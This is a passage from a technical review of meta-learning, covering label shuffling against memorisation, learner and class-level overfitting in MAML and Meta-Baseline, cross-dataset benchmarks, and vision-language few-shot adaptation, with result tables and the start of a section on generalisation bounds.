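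Their condition for a useful augmentation concerns the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the label $Y$ once the picture $X$ is known. With one fixed label per picture, it is zero. Let $\epsilon$ be random noise, independent of the data, that turns each label $y$ into $y' = g(\epsilon, y)$. Suppose also that the picture and its new label together determine both the noise and the old label. Then

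$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon)$$

Each pair $(x, y')$ comes from exactly one combination of $\epsilon$, $x$ and $y$, so its probability is $p(\epsilon)\,p(x, y)$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives $H(X, Y') = H(X, Y) + H(\epsilon)$, and subtracting $H(X)$ from both sides gives the result.

Rajendran and colleagues compare the noise to an encryption key, which the model must recover from the support set. Rotating the pictures adds data but creates no such key. Each picture still has one consistent label, so a network can memorise the labels.

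Shuffling five labels achieves the purpose of the condition but does not satisfy its exact formula. The key is one of 120 possible label orders, so it contains about 6.9 bits. A single query has only five possible answers, so its uncertainty cannot exceed $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Many orders give the same answer for that query, so the answer does not identify the key. Shuffling still raises the answer's uncertainty to its maximum, which is enough to make the picture alone useless for predicting the label.

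Adding more noise can increase error. In the pose experiment, plain MAML had its lowest error with two offsets and meta-regularised MAML with four, and both did worse with more. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that too much label noise makes the training gradients too noisy for the network to fit its tasks.

### Separating shuffling from variety

Standard benchmarks shuffle the labels and choose a new group of classes for every task. To see which matters more, Rajendran and colleagues trained networks on three versions of each benchmark. The first divides the training classes into fixed groups and never changes the labels. The second keeps the groups but shuffles the labels within them. The third is the standard procedure, with random groups and shuffled labels. All tasks are one-shot, and all are five-way except those from D'Claw, a set of photographs of objects in a robot's claw, where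 the network classifies whether the object is the right way round.

| Benchmark and learner | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | Random groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| miniImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| miniImageNet, nearest-centroid | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| miniImageNet, matching network | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
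| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

For MAML on miniImageNet, shuffling labels alone accounted for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained. Random groups added the other 3.3, although they raise the number of possible groups from about a dozen to 7.6 million. Shuffling also mattered more than random groups on D'Claw, but the evidence there is weaker because the figures average three tests with only two objects each.

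Yin and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing fourth version, random groups with fixed labels. Their miniImageNet procedure allows about 340,000 groups, yet MAML scored only 26.3% on novel tasks, compared with 30.2% for the dozen fixed groups here. The comparison is rough because the two papers split the classes differently, but it suggests that having many training tasks does little to help a model generalise to novel ones when a single function from image to label can solve all the training tasks.

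Rajendran and colleagues also take the lower scores of the other two learners, nearest-centroid classifiers and matching networks, as evidence that tasks without mutual exclusivity harm meta-learning in general, but their results suggest another explanation. Both learners compare a query with the support examples, so renumbering the classes changes nothing and they cannot have memorised labels. Shuffling the labels did not change their accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points when the groups changed, probably because fixed groups only require the network to distinguish each class from the same four others.

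### Learner overfitting

Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML networks on miniImageNet with fixed groups and labels, and found both memorisation and learner overfitting, in which a network uses its support sets but only in a way that suits the training tasks. Two runs differed only in their random seed. Training accuracy was high before the inner step in one run, but in the other it was low before the step and high afterwards, which shows that the second network was using the support set. Both did badly on validation classes. With random groups and shuffled labels, the network also depended on its support sets, and its validation accuracy was higher.

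Suppose a network trains on 12 fixed groups with shuffled labels. It could learn to recognise which group the support pictures come from, read the current numbering from their labels, and apply a stored classifier for that group. This method needs the support set every time and works perfectly in training, but it fails on groups the network has not seen. Mutual exclusivity prevents memorisation but not this second shortcut. Avoiding the shortcut requires variety in the classes and groups as well as in the labels.

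*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* argues that label noise does too little to reduce learner overfitting. The network can learn a constant offset by adjusting a single bias, so the augmented tasks add little new information to the starting weights. The paper therefore requires augmentation to make predictions depend more on the support set and to give the outer update information that the original queries lack. By its analysis, label noise does not meet the second requirement.

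Its own method, MetaMix, changes the data that the outer step uses. It blends a support example with a query example, either as raw inputs or at some layer inside the network, and blends their labels in the same random proportion. For classification, it also replaces some of one class's features with another's to create artificial classes. Together, these changes raised MAML's accuracy on fixed-label tasks from 87.4% to 92.1% on 20-way one-shot Omniglot and from 32.9% to 39.3% on one-shot miniImageNet.

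The paper also compared the methods on drug activity, where each task is a laboratory assay and the model predicts how strongly compounds act on the assay's target protein. The data cover 4,276 assays, and the researchers tested the methods on four random sets of 100 held-out assays. The score is $R^2$, the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity. The baseline is a version of MAML that adapts only its last layer.

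| Held-out assays | Baseline | With label noise | With MetaMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
| Set 2 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| Set 3 | 0.268 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| Set 4 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 0.348 |

Label noise helped a little on three of the four sets, and MetaMix helped more on all four. These results support the criticism, though the largest gain in mean $R^2$ was only 0.075.

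### Pushing the adapted weights apart

Pan and colleagues left the data alone and added a penalty to the training loss. When MAML memorises, its inner step hardly moves the weights, so the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ and $\theta_j'$ for two tasks are nearly the same. The penalty rewards distance between them, relative to a measure $d(g_i, g_j)$ of how different the tasks themselves are:

$$\text{query loss} + \lambda\left(\eta - \frac{d(\theta_i', \theta_j')}{d(g_i, g_j)}\right)$$

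Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ is a target for the ratio. On fixed-label 20-way one-shot Omniglot, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy on novel tasks from 22.5% to 58.4%.

The best accuracy, 58%, may be partly luck. In the published algorithm, the target $\eta$ is a constant added to the loss, so it cannot affect the gradients or the trained network. Yet with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, setting $\eta$ to 1, 2 and 3 gave accuracies of 58%, 42% and 37%. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, these differences are due to chance. All six settings tested did at least slightly better than plain MAML.

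They also tested a memory-augmented network, which reads the support set as a sequence and summarises it. For this network they pushed the summaries of different tasks apart, and here the formula does penalise any departure from the target ratio. In five-way one-shot Omniglot, the network scored 45% with shuffled labels and 23% with fixed ones, which the best version of the penalty raised to 59%. In ten-way tasks it scored 32% with shuffled labels, 11% with fixed ones and 26% with the penalty, which therefore recovered most of the loss but did not match shuffling. The penalty also took a lot of work to tune, so shuffling is simpler wherever the labels allow it.

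### From memorising tasks to learning unseen datasets

If more varied tasks prevent both failures, one can ask how many tasks a network needs. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied this by manufacturing tasks from a single dataset, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each task they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random permutation $\rho$ of the ten labels. Every image $x$ with label $y$ then became

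$$(x, y) \mapsto (Ax,\ \rho(y))$$

The matrix mixes all the pixels, so the image looks like noise to a person, but similar digits usually stay similar when mixed by the same matrix. A transformer took a sequence of up to 100 of these images and predicted each one's label, given the earlier images and their labels, so any learning from examples had to happen in context.

These tasks are not mutually exclusive even though their labels are permuted, because each permutation belongs to one matrix and the mixed image carries traces of that matrix. A large enough network can therefore identify the task from a single image and output the labels it has stored for that task. As with canonical poses, storing more tasks takes more capacity.

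The tests separate the two kinds of generalisation unusually well because all test images were held out of training. Accuracy with a familiar matrix and permutation therefore corresponds to $E_{\text{fresh}}$, and accuracy with new ones to $E_{\text{novel}}$. For each kind of task, the researchers measured how much accuracy rose from the first prediction in a sequence, when the network had seen no labelled examples, to the last. This extends to in-context learners the check on accuracy before adaptation.

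As the number of training tasks grew, the network went through three phases:

- **Task memorisation.** It was right from the first image of a familiar task, and further examples added nothing.
- **Task identification.** It improved with examples on familiar tasks but not on new ones. This is learner overfitting, since the network used the examples only to work out which stored task it was facing.
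- **General learning.** It improved with examples on new tasks as well, including tasks made from a different dataset.

Reaching the last phase required a sufficiently large network and at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) training tasks. The change was abrupt for MNIST. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks, almost every run ended with either a memorising or a general solution. Some runs began to find the general solution at around 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with larger numbers. The transition was smoother for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, so the threshold is not universal. Transformers trained on linear regression also show a threshold in the number of tasks.

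An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time never learned to solve new tasks, because a single image does not show which permutation the task uses. Larger versions could fit proportionally more training tasks, but they could not solve new ones either.

A network trained on transformed MNIST could also learn from other datasets. The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Chance accuracy is 10%. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers.

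| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74% | 62% | 53% | 19% | 15% |
| LSTM | 25% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| VSML | 79% | 68% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| MAML | 54% | 48% | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| Gradient descent, no meta-training | 70% | 51% | 38% | 15% | 10% |

The transformer beat gradient descent on all five datasets, which is good evidence that it had learned a fairly general way to learn. It did slightly worse than VSML, a network with built-in symmetries that favour general learning. MAML did worse than plain gradient descent on three of the five datasets. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML works mainly by reusing features, which help little when every task scrambles the pixels differently.

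All the learners stayed close to chance on photographs, and 99 examples are probably too few to learn such images without prior knowledge of what pictures look like. When the images first went through a network trained on ImageNet, the transformer reached about 45% on CIFAR10 with 100 examples, though it had never trained on CIFAR10.

The weak result of the LSTM, a recurrent network, suggests that memory is another requirement. An LSTM has to compress all its earlier input into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access every earlier example. Across several architectures, the size of this working memory predicted performance better than the number of weights did.

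Large numbers of tasks also made training harder. With 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. With more tasks, it stayed flat for longer, and in some runs it had still not dropped after 50,000 steps. One effective remedy was to use the same label permutation for part of every training batch. This brings back some of the fixed labels that caused trouble in Omniglot, but here the network first memorised the common permutation and then went on to learn in general, presumably because memorisation was not enough for the rest of the batch, where the permutations were random.

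### Later work on the choice of tasks

More recent papers have looked at which tasks a model trains on as well as how many. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (2024) scored 40 sets of sampled tasks for complexity and trained MAML on the sets with the highest and lowest scores. MAML overfitted or underfitted depending on the set, and training on the more complex tasks gave better results without overfitting. The paper attributes both failures to MAML's way of learning and proposes a regulariser that reduced them.

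*Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) varied the number of classes per task, which most benchmarks hold constant. Its Omniglot tasks had 5 to 20 classes and its miniImageNet tasks had 5 to 10. A learner whose output layer changed with the number of classes outperformed one whose output layer was fixed. The paper attributes the improvement to the mixture of tasks, since training on one kind of task can produce a model that performs well only on that kind.

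## Recognising new images, new classes and new datasets

Shuffled labels stop a network from memorising the label of each class, but the network may still do much better on the classes it trained on than on new ones. Chen and colleagues tested networks on few-shot tasks built from unseen images of the training classes, which they call base classes, and of held-out classes, which they call novel classes. The task gap is the difference between accuracy on base classes and accuracy on novel classes.

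### The two stages of Meta-Baseline

Meta-Baseline is a method that trains one network twice on the same base classes. The first stage, classification, is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network learns to choose among all the base classes at once (64 on miniImageNet). The researchers then remove the last layer, which has one output per base class and so cannot identify new ones, and keep the rest as an encoder that turns an image into a vector. This encoder can already solve few-shot tasks when used in a nearest-centroid classifier that compares vectors by angle.

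The meta-learning stage then trains the encoder on this procedure. Each round draws a few tasks from the base classes and updates the encoder according to its predictions for the queries. The probabilities follow the usual nearest-centroid formula, with $\tau \cos(e(x), c_k)$ in place of the negative distance. The factor $\tau$ starts at 10 and is learned along with the encoder. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, without $\tau$ the network could not give more than 65% probability to one of five classes.

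The meta-learning stage raised accuracy on novel miniImageNet classes from 58.9% to 63.2% in one-shot tasks and from 77.8% to 79.3% in five-shot tasks. On tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 351 base classes, it added half a percentage point in one-shot tasks and nothing in five-shot tasks. Chen and colleagues also made a benchmark by splitting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 800 base and 200 novel classes, where the stage added about three points in one-shot tasks and nothing in five-shot tasks. The five-shot gains were probably smaller because a plain average of five images per class is already a good estimate of the class's centre.

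### Rising base accuracy and falling novel accuracy

For miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, these scores come from the version that did best on validation classes, but during the meta-learning stage, accuracy on novel classes could fall while accuracy on base classes kept rising. The same happened with 800 base classes, in both a smaller and a larger network.

If the network had been fitting particular images, accuracy on unseen images of the base classes should also have fallen, and a larger dataset should have helped, but neither happened. Chen and colleagues therefore call the problem class-level overfitting. The network becomes better at telling its training classes apart, but this improvement carries over only to new images of those classes, not to new classes.

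They also ran the meta-learning stage on a network that had skipped the classification stage. The table gives five-way accuracy on miniImageNet.

| Task | Training | Base classes | Novel classes | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | Classification, then meta-learning | 86.42% | 63.33% | 23.1 points |
| 1-shot | Meta-learning only | 86.74% | 58.54% | 28.2 points |
| 5-shot | Classification, then meta-learning | 93.54% | 80.02% | 13.5 points |
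| 5-shot | Meta-learning only | 94.47% | 74.95% | 19.5 points |

On new images of familiar classes, the network that skipped classification did as well as the other network or slightly better. On novel classes it was about five points worse. The 20 novel classes may be harder to tell apart than the 64 base classes, which could explain part of each network's gap between the two. It cannot explain why the gap was wider for the network that skipped classification, because both networks faced the same classes.

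The choice of distance also affects accuracy. After the classification stage alone, comparing images by angle gave 60.6% accuracy in one-shot tasks, while comparing them by squared Euclidean distance gave 56.3%. After meta-learning, the figures were 63.3% and 60.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the distance already suits the encoder, meta-learning changes the encoder less and so preserves more of what transfers to new classes.

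Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning*. In the meta-learning stage, five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet's validation classes rose briefly, then dropped below that of a nearest-centroid classifier that had never had a classification stage. The drop also occurred with four other distance measures. When they froze the encoder at various points, refitted the old classification layer and tested the network on ordinary classification, that accuracy declined too. Training on five-way tasks therefore seems to erode distinctions the network needed to choose among all its classes at once.

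The proposed remedy is to do both kinds of training at once. Each update to the encoder combines the gradient from a few-shot task with a correction from the gradient of ordinary classification over all the base classes. This improved the methods it was added to by about one percentage point, a modest gain if the conflict between the two kinds of training is the main obstacle.

### Reshuffling the classes

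If class-level overfitting is the right explanation, meta-learning should help more when the novel classes resemble the base classes. Chen and colleagues tested this on tieredImageNet, whose 608 classes fall into 34 broader categories. The standard split keeps each category whole, so the training and test classes come from different categories. For comparison, they also split the classes at random, which spreads related classes across training and test. They then made a smaller version of each split with 64 base classes of 600 images each.

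| Training classes | Split | After classification, 1-shot | After meta-learning, 1-shot | Gain, 1-shot | Gain, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | By category | 56.91% | 58.44% | 1.53 | 0.33 |
| 64 | Shuffled | 61.64% | 65.88% | 4.24 | 1.32 |
| 351 | By category | 68.76% | 69.52% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 351 | Shuffled | 77.67% | 80.48% | 2.81 | 0.09 |

Shuffling nearly tripled the one-shot gain with 64 base classes, from 1.53 to 4.24 points, and more than tripled it with 351. The account predicts this, but shuffling changes the test classes themselves as well as their relation to the training classes. Five classes from all over ImageNet are usually easier to tell apart than five from a few categories, and meta-learning may gain more on easier tasks.

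The effect of the number of classes is harder to reconcile with the account. A training set with 351 base classes covers the space of possible classes better than one with 64, so meta-learning should have gained more, but it gained less in both splits. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary classification also transfers better when it has more classes to learn from, leaving less for meta-learning to improve. They expect the ranking to reverse if the base classes are similar enough to the novel ones, since novel accuracy should then converge on base accuracy.

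### Features that the training classes do not need

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) propose a mechanism for class-level overfitting that they call supervision collapse. A network trained to recognise classes keeps the information that separates those classes and loses the rest. For example, commercial aircraft form a single class in ImageNet. Training on ImageNet does not reward a network for representing the differences between airliners, and the loss falls when the network represents them all alike. The network then retains little information for identifying the model of an aircraft in a new task.

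Zeng (2025), in *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, gives a simpler illustration. A network that has learned to sort fruit by kind places red and green apples close together and red apples far from red strawberries. A new task that sorts fruit by colour needs red apples to be close to red strawberries and far from green apples.

Doersch and colleagues used the ImageNet split from *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which divides classes by meaning. The 158 validation classes are all carnivores, the 130 test classes are all devices, and the other 712 are for training. On few-shot tasks from the validation classes, a nearest-centroid classifier reached about 50% accuracy, where chance is roughly 5%. A network trained on those classes in the ordinary way reached 84% when choosing among the same options.

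The comparison overstates how much new classes reduce performance. The ordinary network had learned each class from about 1,300 images, while the few-shot learner had only a support set, so some of the 34-point gap is due to the difference in the number of examples.

The images that the network treats as alike provide better evidence. Doersch and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of devices from the test classes and found each picture's nine nearest neighbours among images from the training and test classes. Although 130 images of the correct class were available each time, only 34% of the pictures had even one of them among their neighbours, while 55% had two or more neighbours from the same wrong training class. The network matched a bassoon with letter openers and a screw with buckeyes, and in one case all nine neighbours came from a single wrong class. It seems to have relied on some pattern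 that had distinguished a training class and ignored the rest of the picture. If the devices had merely been unfamiliar, the errors would have been scattered across classes.

Training only on tasks made up of related classes can cause another kind of loss. Triantafillou and colleagues designed their ImageNet tasks this way, grouping several insects or several vehicles together. A network trained only on such tasks is never trained to distinguish insects from vehicles, and Doersch and colleagues found that its vectors were comparable only within a single task. Nearest neighbours became meaningful, even for training classes, only after they mixed unrelated classes into the training tasks and changed how the network normalised its activations. Part of the benefit of Meta-Baseline's classification stage may be that it makes vectors comparable across tasks, since it trains the network to separate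 every class from every other.

To address this, they changed half of the training tasks to recognising individual images. Each support image became its own class, and the queries were cropped or recoloured copies of the support images. To match them, the network had to keep details that distinguish two pictures of the same class. After this training, the share of device pictures with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34% to 49%, and the share with two or more neighbours from the same wrong training class fell from 55% to 43%.

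Few-shot accuracy on Omniglot characters rose from 50% to 69%, although the network had trained only on photographs. The gain on new ImageNet classes was about one percentage point. Cropping and recolouring without the new matching exercise lowered accuracy on almost every dataset, so the benefit did not come from varied images alone. The benefit also depended on the details of normalisation. In another configuration, the same exercises cut accuracy on birds from 72% to 61%.

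They also replaced the single vector per image with a grid of local features, and compared each part of a query with the matching parts of the support images, since a wing or a wheel may be familiar even when the whole object is not. This raised accuracy on aircraft from 52% to 80% and on new ImageNet classes from 52% to 62%. It helped less with textures, which have no parts to match.

### Fine-tuning and MAML on near and distant tasks

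The same loss of information might explain why earlier comparisons found that MAML often beats fine-tuning when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but that fine-tuning can win when they do not. The difference is surprising because MAML behaves much like fine-tuning on a new image task, changing mostly its last layer. Huisman's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Understanding deep meta-learning* (2024), attributes the difference to what each method optimises. Fine-tuning first finds weights that already do well on the training data, whereas MAML's outer loss measures only performance after the inner steps.

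A toy problem with a single weight $x$ shows the consequence. Suppose the two training tasks have the losses

$$\ell_1(x) = 1.3\,(x-5)^2, \qquad \ell_2(x) = \begin{cases}(x-100)^2 & x > 50\\ -5x + 2750 & x \le 50\end{cases}$$

Below 50, the second task's loss is high but too flat to pull the weight out of the first task's steep valley, so fine-tuning's initial training settles near 5 and never learns the second task. MAML with 25 inner steps starts at about 85, where both losses are well above their minimums, but it can reach either minimum from there. With only five inner steps, it cannot get past the plateau from the far side, and the result depends on where training began.

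MAML's starting weights are therefore specialised for short adaptation to tasks like those in training. Huisman found two signs of this in experiments on miniImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. Replacing MAML's learned output layer with a random one lowered its accuracy on new tasks, and hundreds of further gradient steps did not make up the difference. Training with more support images per class also lowered its one-shot accuracy, presumably because the weights were no longer trained to avoid overfitting to a single image.

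Specialisation should make a network's features narrower. To measure their breadth, Huisman froze each trained network below its output layer, then trained a new output layer on plenty of images to tell all the held-out classes apart at once. Fine-tuning's features did best in every setting, while MAML's became less useful as the network grew deeper. On this account, fine-tuning has a wide range of features to use when a task is unlike those in training, which MAML lacks.

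The direct evidence for that last step is weak. Across the methods, the breadth of the features correlated only weakly with few-shot accuracy. For MAML, the correlation was −0.85 when it was trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, and +0.90 when it was trained on birds and tested on miniImageNet. These correlations are based on only three network designs, and Huisman advises interpreting them with great care. MAML also did best with the shallowest network in all settings, including the transfers from one dataset to the other, so distance alone does not determine which method performs best.

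### Whole datasets held out

Triantafillou and colleagues built Meta-Dataset to test larger changes than new classes from a familiar dataset. It combines ten image datasets, including ImageNet, Omniglot, and datasets of aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and quick sketches. Each task uses classes from a single dataset, usually 5 to 50 of them, and the number of support images varies between classes. Eight of the datasets supply classes for training, validation and testing. The other two, traffic signs and MSCOCO (objects cropped from everyday scenes), are used only for testing. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a later version of the benchmark with 13 datasets, five of which are held out of training entirely.

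Researchers can also train on ImageNet alone and test on all the other datasets. The table compares two learners in this setting, using figures that Doersch and colleagues collected.

| Test tasks | Fine-tuning | Nearest-centroid |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| Birds | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| Objects in everyday scenes | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Quick sketches | 42.6% | 49.0% |
| Omniglot characters | 60.9% | 60.0% |
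| Aircraft | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Traffic signs | 66.8% | 47.1% |

The nearest-centroid classifier did better than fine-tuning on new ImageNet classes and on birds, which make up 20 of ImageNet's training classes. Fine-tuning did better by 16 points on aircraft and by 20 on traffic signs. The training classes had done little to teach the network the distinctions needed for those two datasets, and some adjustment to the new images helps there. But fine-tuning did six points worse on sketches, even though they look nothing like photographs.

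When Meta-Baseline was trained on all eight datasets, its meta-learning stage changed the accuracy reached by its classification stage. I have grouped those changes here.

| Test tasks | After classification | After meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 81.7% |
| Quick sketches | 62.7% | 74.5% |
| Fungi | 55.4% | 60.2% |
| Birds | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Flowers | 90.6% | 83.8% |
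| Textures | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Traffic signs (dataset held out) | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| MSCOCO (dataset held out) | 53.1% | 43.6% |

On new classes from the eight familiar datasets, meta-learning raised average accuracy by 2.4 points, though accuracy rose sharply on some datasets and fell sharply on others. On each of the two unfamiliar datasets, it lowered accuracy by almost ten points. Chen and colleagues note that the gains occur mostly on datasets unlike ImageNet. They explain that ImageNet supplied half of the batches in the classification stage, which left less for meta-learning to improve on similar images. Two held-out datasets are a small sample, but the losses on them look like overfitting to the training datasets, similar to the overfitting to training classes seen within a single dataset.

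Training on more datasets did not help much with unfamiliar ones. The classification stage scored 16 points higher on new aircraft classes and eight points higher on new Omniglot characters when trained on all eight datasets rather than on ImageNet alone. Among the unfamiliar datasets, it gained only three points on traffic signs and lost nearly three on MSCOCO.

### Rankings that change with the kind of novelty

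A method that does better than others on one kind of test can therefore do worse on another. Setlur and colleagues examined this with four learners: MAML, a nearest-centroid classifier, and two that fit a linear classifier to the encoder's vectors for each support set, one by ridge regression and the other with a support vector machine (SVM). In the table's shoe tasks, the learner must decide whether a shoe has a given pair of attributes. All tasks have five support images per class.

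| Learner | Shoes, familiar attributes | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-centroid | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| MAML (first-order) | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

The nearest-centroid classifier did best on familiar shoe attributes, and the SVM did best on novel miniImageNet classes. This comparison alone is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many ways. Setlur and colleagues also tested the same learners on unused images of the training classes in miniImageNet and three other benchmarks, and the ranking was the same as on the familiar shoe attributes. So on miniImageNet, the best learner for new images is not the best one for new classes. Meta-Baseline and an ordinary classifier also beat all four learners on novel classes but did not match the best of them on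 base classes, which supports the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found.

New shoe attributes are also novel, but they did not change the ranking. A method's success on novel image classes therefore does not guarantee success on other novel tasks.

Training choices can also affect base and novel classes differently. Using more classes per training task made the nearest-centroid classifier more accurate on novel classes but less accurate on base classes. On another benchmark, MAML did better on base classes with a high learning rate and on novel classes with a low one. Always using the same few images of a class as support raised novel accuracy but lowered base accuracy, as one might expect from training on less varied tasks. Someone who wants a model for new users of a familiar kind could easily make it worse by copying a setting chosen for novel classes.

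In *Meta Omnium*, Bohdal, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended the test to other kinds of vision problem. Their benchmark covers classification, segmentation (marking out an object's pixels) and locating body joints. Within each, they trained on some datasets, then tested on new classes from those datasets and on datasets not used in training. Neither test uses the training classes, so the benchmark compares two kinds of novel task and does not measure $E_{\text{fresh}}$.

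The largest reversal was in locating joints. Meta-Curvature, a variant of MAML that also learns how to scale and rotate its gradient steps, trained on cats and dogs. It located 43.5% of joints correctly on cows, the best result of any method, but only 16.0% on people, the worst. Plain MAML scored 25.4% on cows and 33.0% on people. The learned changes to the gradient steps apparently helped Meta-Curvature adapt to animals similar to those it trained on, but not to people.

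Even so, the nearest-centroid learner had the best average rank on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. It and the other leading meta-learners beat fine-tuning on both, unlike on Meta-Dataset's aircraft and traffic signs. Some scores were higher on the unfamiliar datasets. MAML, for example, classified 58.7% of images correctly in familiar datasets and 61.6% in unfamiliar ones, probably because the unfamiliar datasets were easier. Raw differences between datasets are therefore a poor measure of how much novelty reduces accuracy, and comparisons between methods on the same data are safer.

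Bohdal and colleagues trained models on three kinds of problem and tested them on a fourth, regression. The four regression datasets include the 15 test objects from the pose experiment. In several cases, the models did no better than always predicting the average answer.

### Choosing a model with validation tasks

These reversals make it hard to choose a model before the test. Training produces many versions of a network, one after each pass through the data, and researchers normally keep the one that does best on the validation classes. Choosing by validation performance works in ordinary supervised learning because the validation and test examples come from the same distribution, but in few-shot benchmarks the validation classes differ from both the training and test classes.

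Setlur and colleagues tracked a nearest-centroid classifier through training on miniImageNet. Accuracy on validation classes mostly held steady or rose, but accuracy on test classes began to fall after the 30th pass. Among versions saved after that point, rankings by validation and test accuracy had a correlation of about −0.12, where 1 means complete agreement. On FC-100, a benchmark that assigns whole categories of classes to training, validation or testing, the version chosen by validation accuracy scored between 0.7 and 1.2 points below the best version available, a substantial gap given that rival methods often differ by less than 1.5 points.

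One could instead choose the model version with the highest accuracy on new images of the base classes. This worked well on tieredImageNet, because base and novel accuracy rose together. It failed badly on a benchmark of small CIFAR images. After the 20th training pass, the SVM learner kept improving on base classes but got worse on novel ones, so this rule would have picked one of the worse versions. Bohdal and colleagues score each configuration on both validation classes from familiar datasets and separate validation datasets, then choose the one with the best average.

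Whichever rule they use, researchers also need more than the usual 20 test classes to judge the result. With 160 test classes, the worse of two methods that differed by half a point never won in 100 trials.

### Base and novel classes in vision-language models

Much current work on few-shot recognition starts from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learned from huge numbers of captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Researchers adapt such a model with up to 16 images per class, then test how well it recognises other classes. *PERL* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers split each dataset's classes into base and novel halves, train the model on the base half, and measure its accuracy on both. In a second test, they train the model on ImageNet and evaluate it on other datasets without further training. *ToolFG*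 (2026) applies the base and novel split to image datasets of birds, flowers, cars, pets and aircraft, and keeps even the names of the novel classes out of training.

"Novel" has a different meaning here, because the model gets only the names of the novel classes, not support images. The test therefore does not measure $E_{\text{novel}}$ as defined earlier. CLIP's training captions may also have included these classes, so a low novel score mainly shows how much the adaptation has damaged the model's earlier abilities.

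The damage can be severe. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these averages over its datasets, with 16 training images per base class:

| Method | What it trains | Base | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Small additions to the weight matrices | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| CoOp | The text surrounding the class name | 85.2% | 69.0% |
| BitFit | Only the constant terms in each layer | 86.3% | 74.7% |
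| LayerNorm | Only the normalisation layers | 79.3% | 74.8% |

LoRA and BitFit differ by less than a point on base classes but by almost 40 points on novel ones, so, as with Meta-Baseline, accuracy on base classes gives almost no indication of accuracy on novel ones. LoRA's novel accuracy is also far below the 64.1% listed for CLIP with no adaptation. Training fewer weights does not always prevent this drop, since ProGrad, which like CoOp adjusts only the text, fell to 43.9%.

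The problem of choosing settings has carried over as well. *PRiSM* (2026) argues that a separate validation set is unrealistic when a user has only a few labelled images, and fixes one configuration on ImageNet for ten other datasets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much such a restriction lowers accuracy. It trains simple classifiers on frozen encoders and chooses one configuration by average validation accuracy over ten datasets. Leaving the test dataset out of that choice made no difference with one encoder and lowered accuracy by half a point with a combination of two. The settings may transfer so well because they cannot push a frozen encoder towards the training classes.

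## Error bounds for recurring and unseen tasks

The experiments so far measured error on particular datasets. Theorists try to bound it in advance from the number of tasks, the number of examples per task and some properties of the learner. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives two bounds for MAML, one for recurring tasks, which are training tasks that return with fresh examples, and one for unseen tasks. On recurring tasks, the excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of training examples. The bound for an unseen task adds a term for the distance between that task's data distribution and those of the training tasks, and more examples from the training tasks do not reduce this term.

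Papers on these bounds use the same letters for different things. Here $n$ is always the number of training tasks, $m$ the number of examples per task, and $k$ the number of support examples in one inner step.

### What the MAML analysis assumes

Fallah and colleagues study MAML with a single inner gradient step. Let $F_i(\theta)$ be the expected loss on task $i$ after that step, averaged over support sets $S$ of $k$ examples and over fresh queries $z$. Let $F$ be its average over the training tasks:

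$$F_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{S,\,z\sim D_i}\big[\ell\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_S(\theta),\, z\big)\big], \qquad F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(\theta)$$

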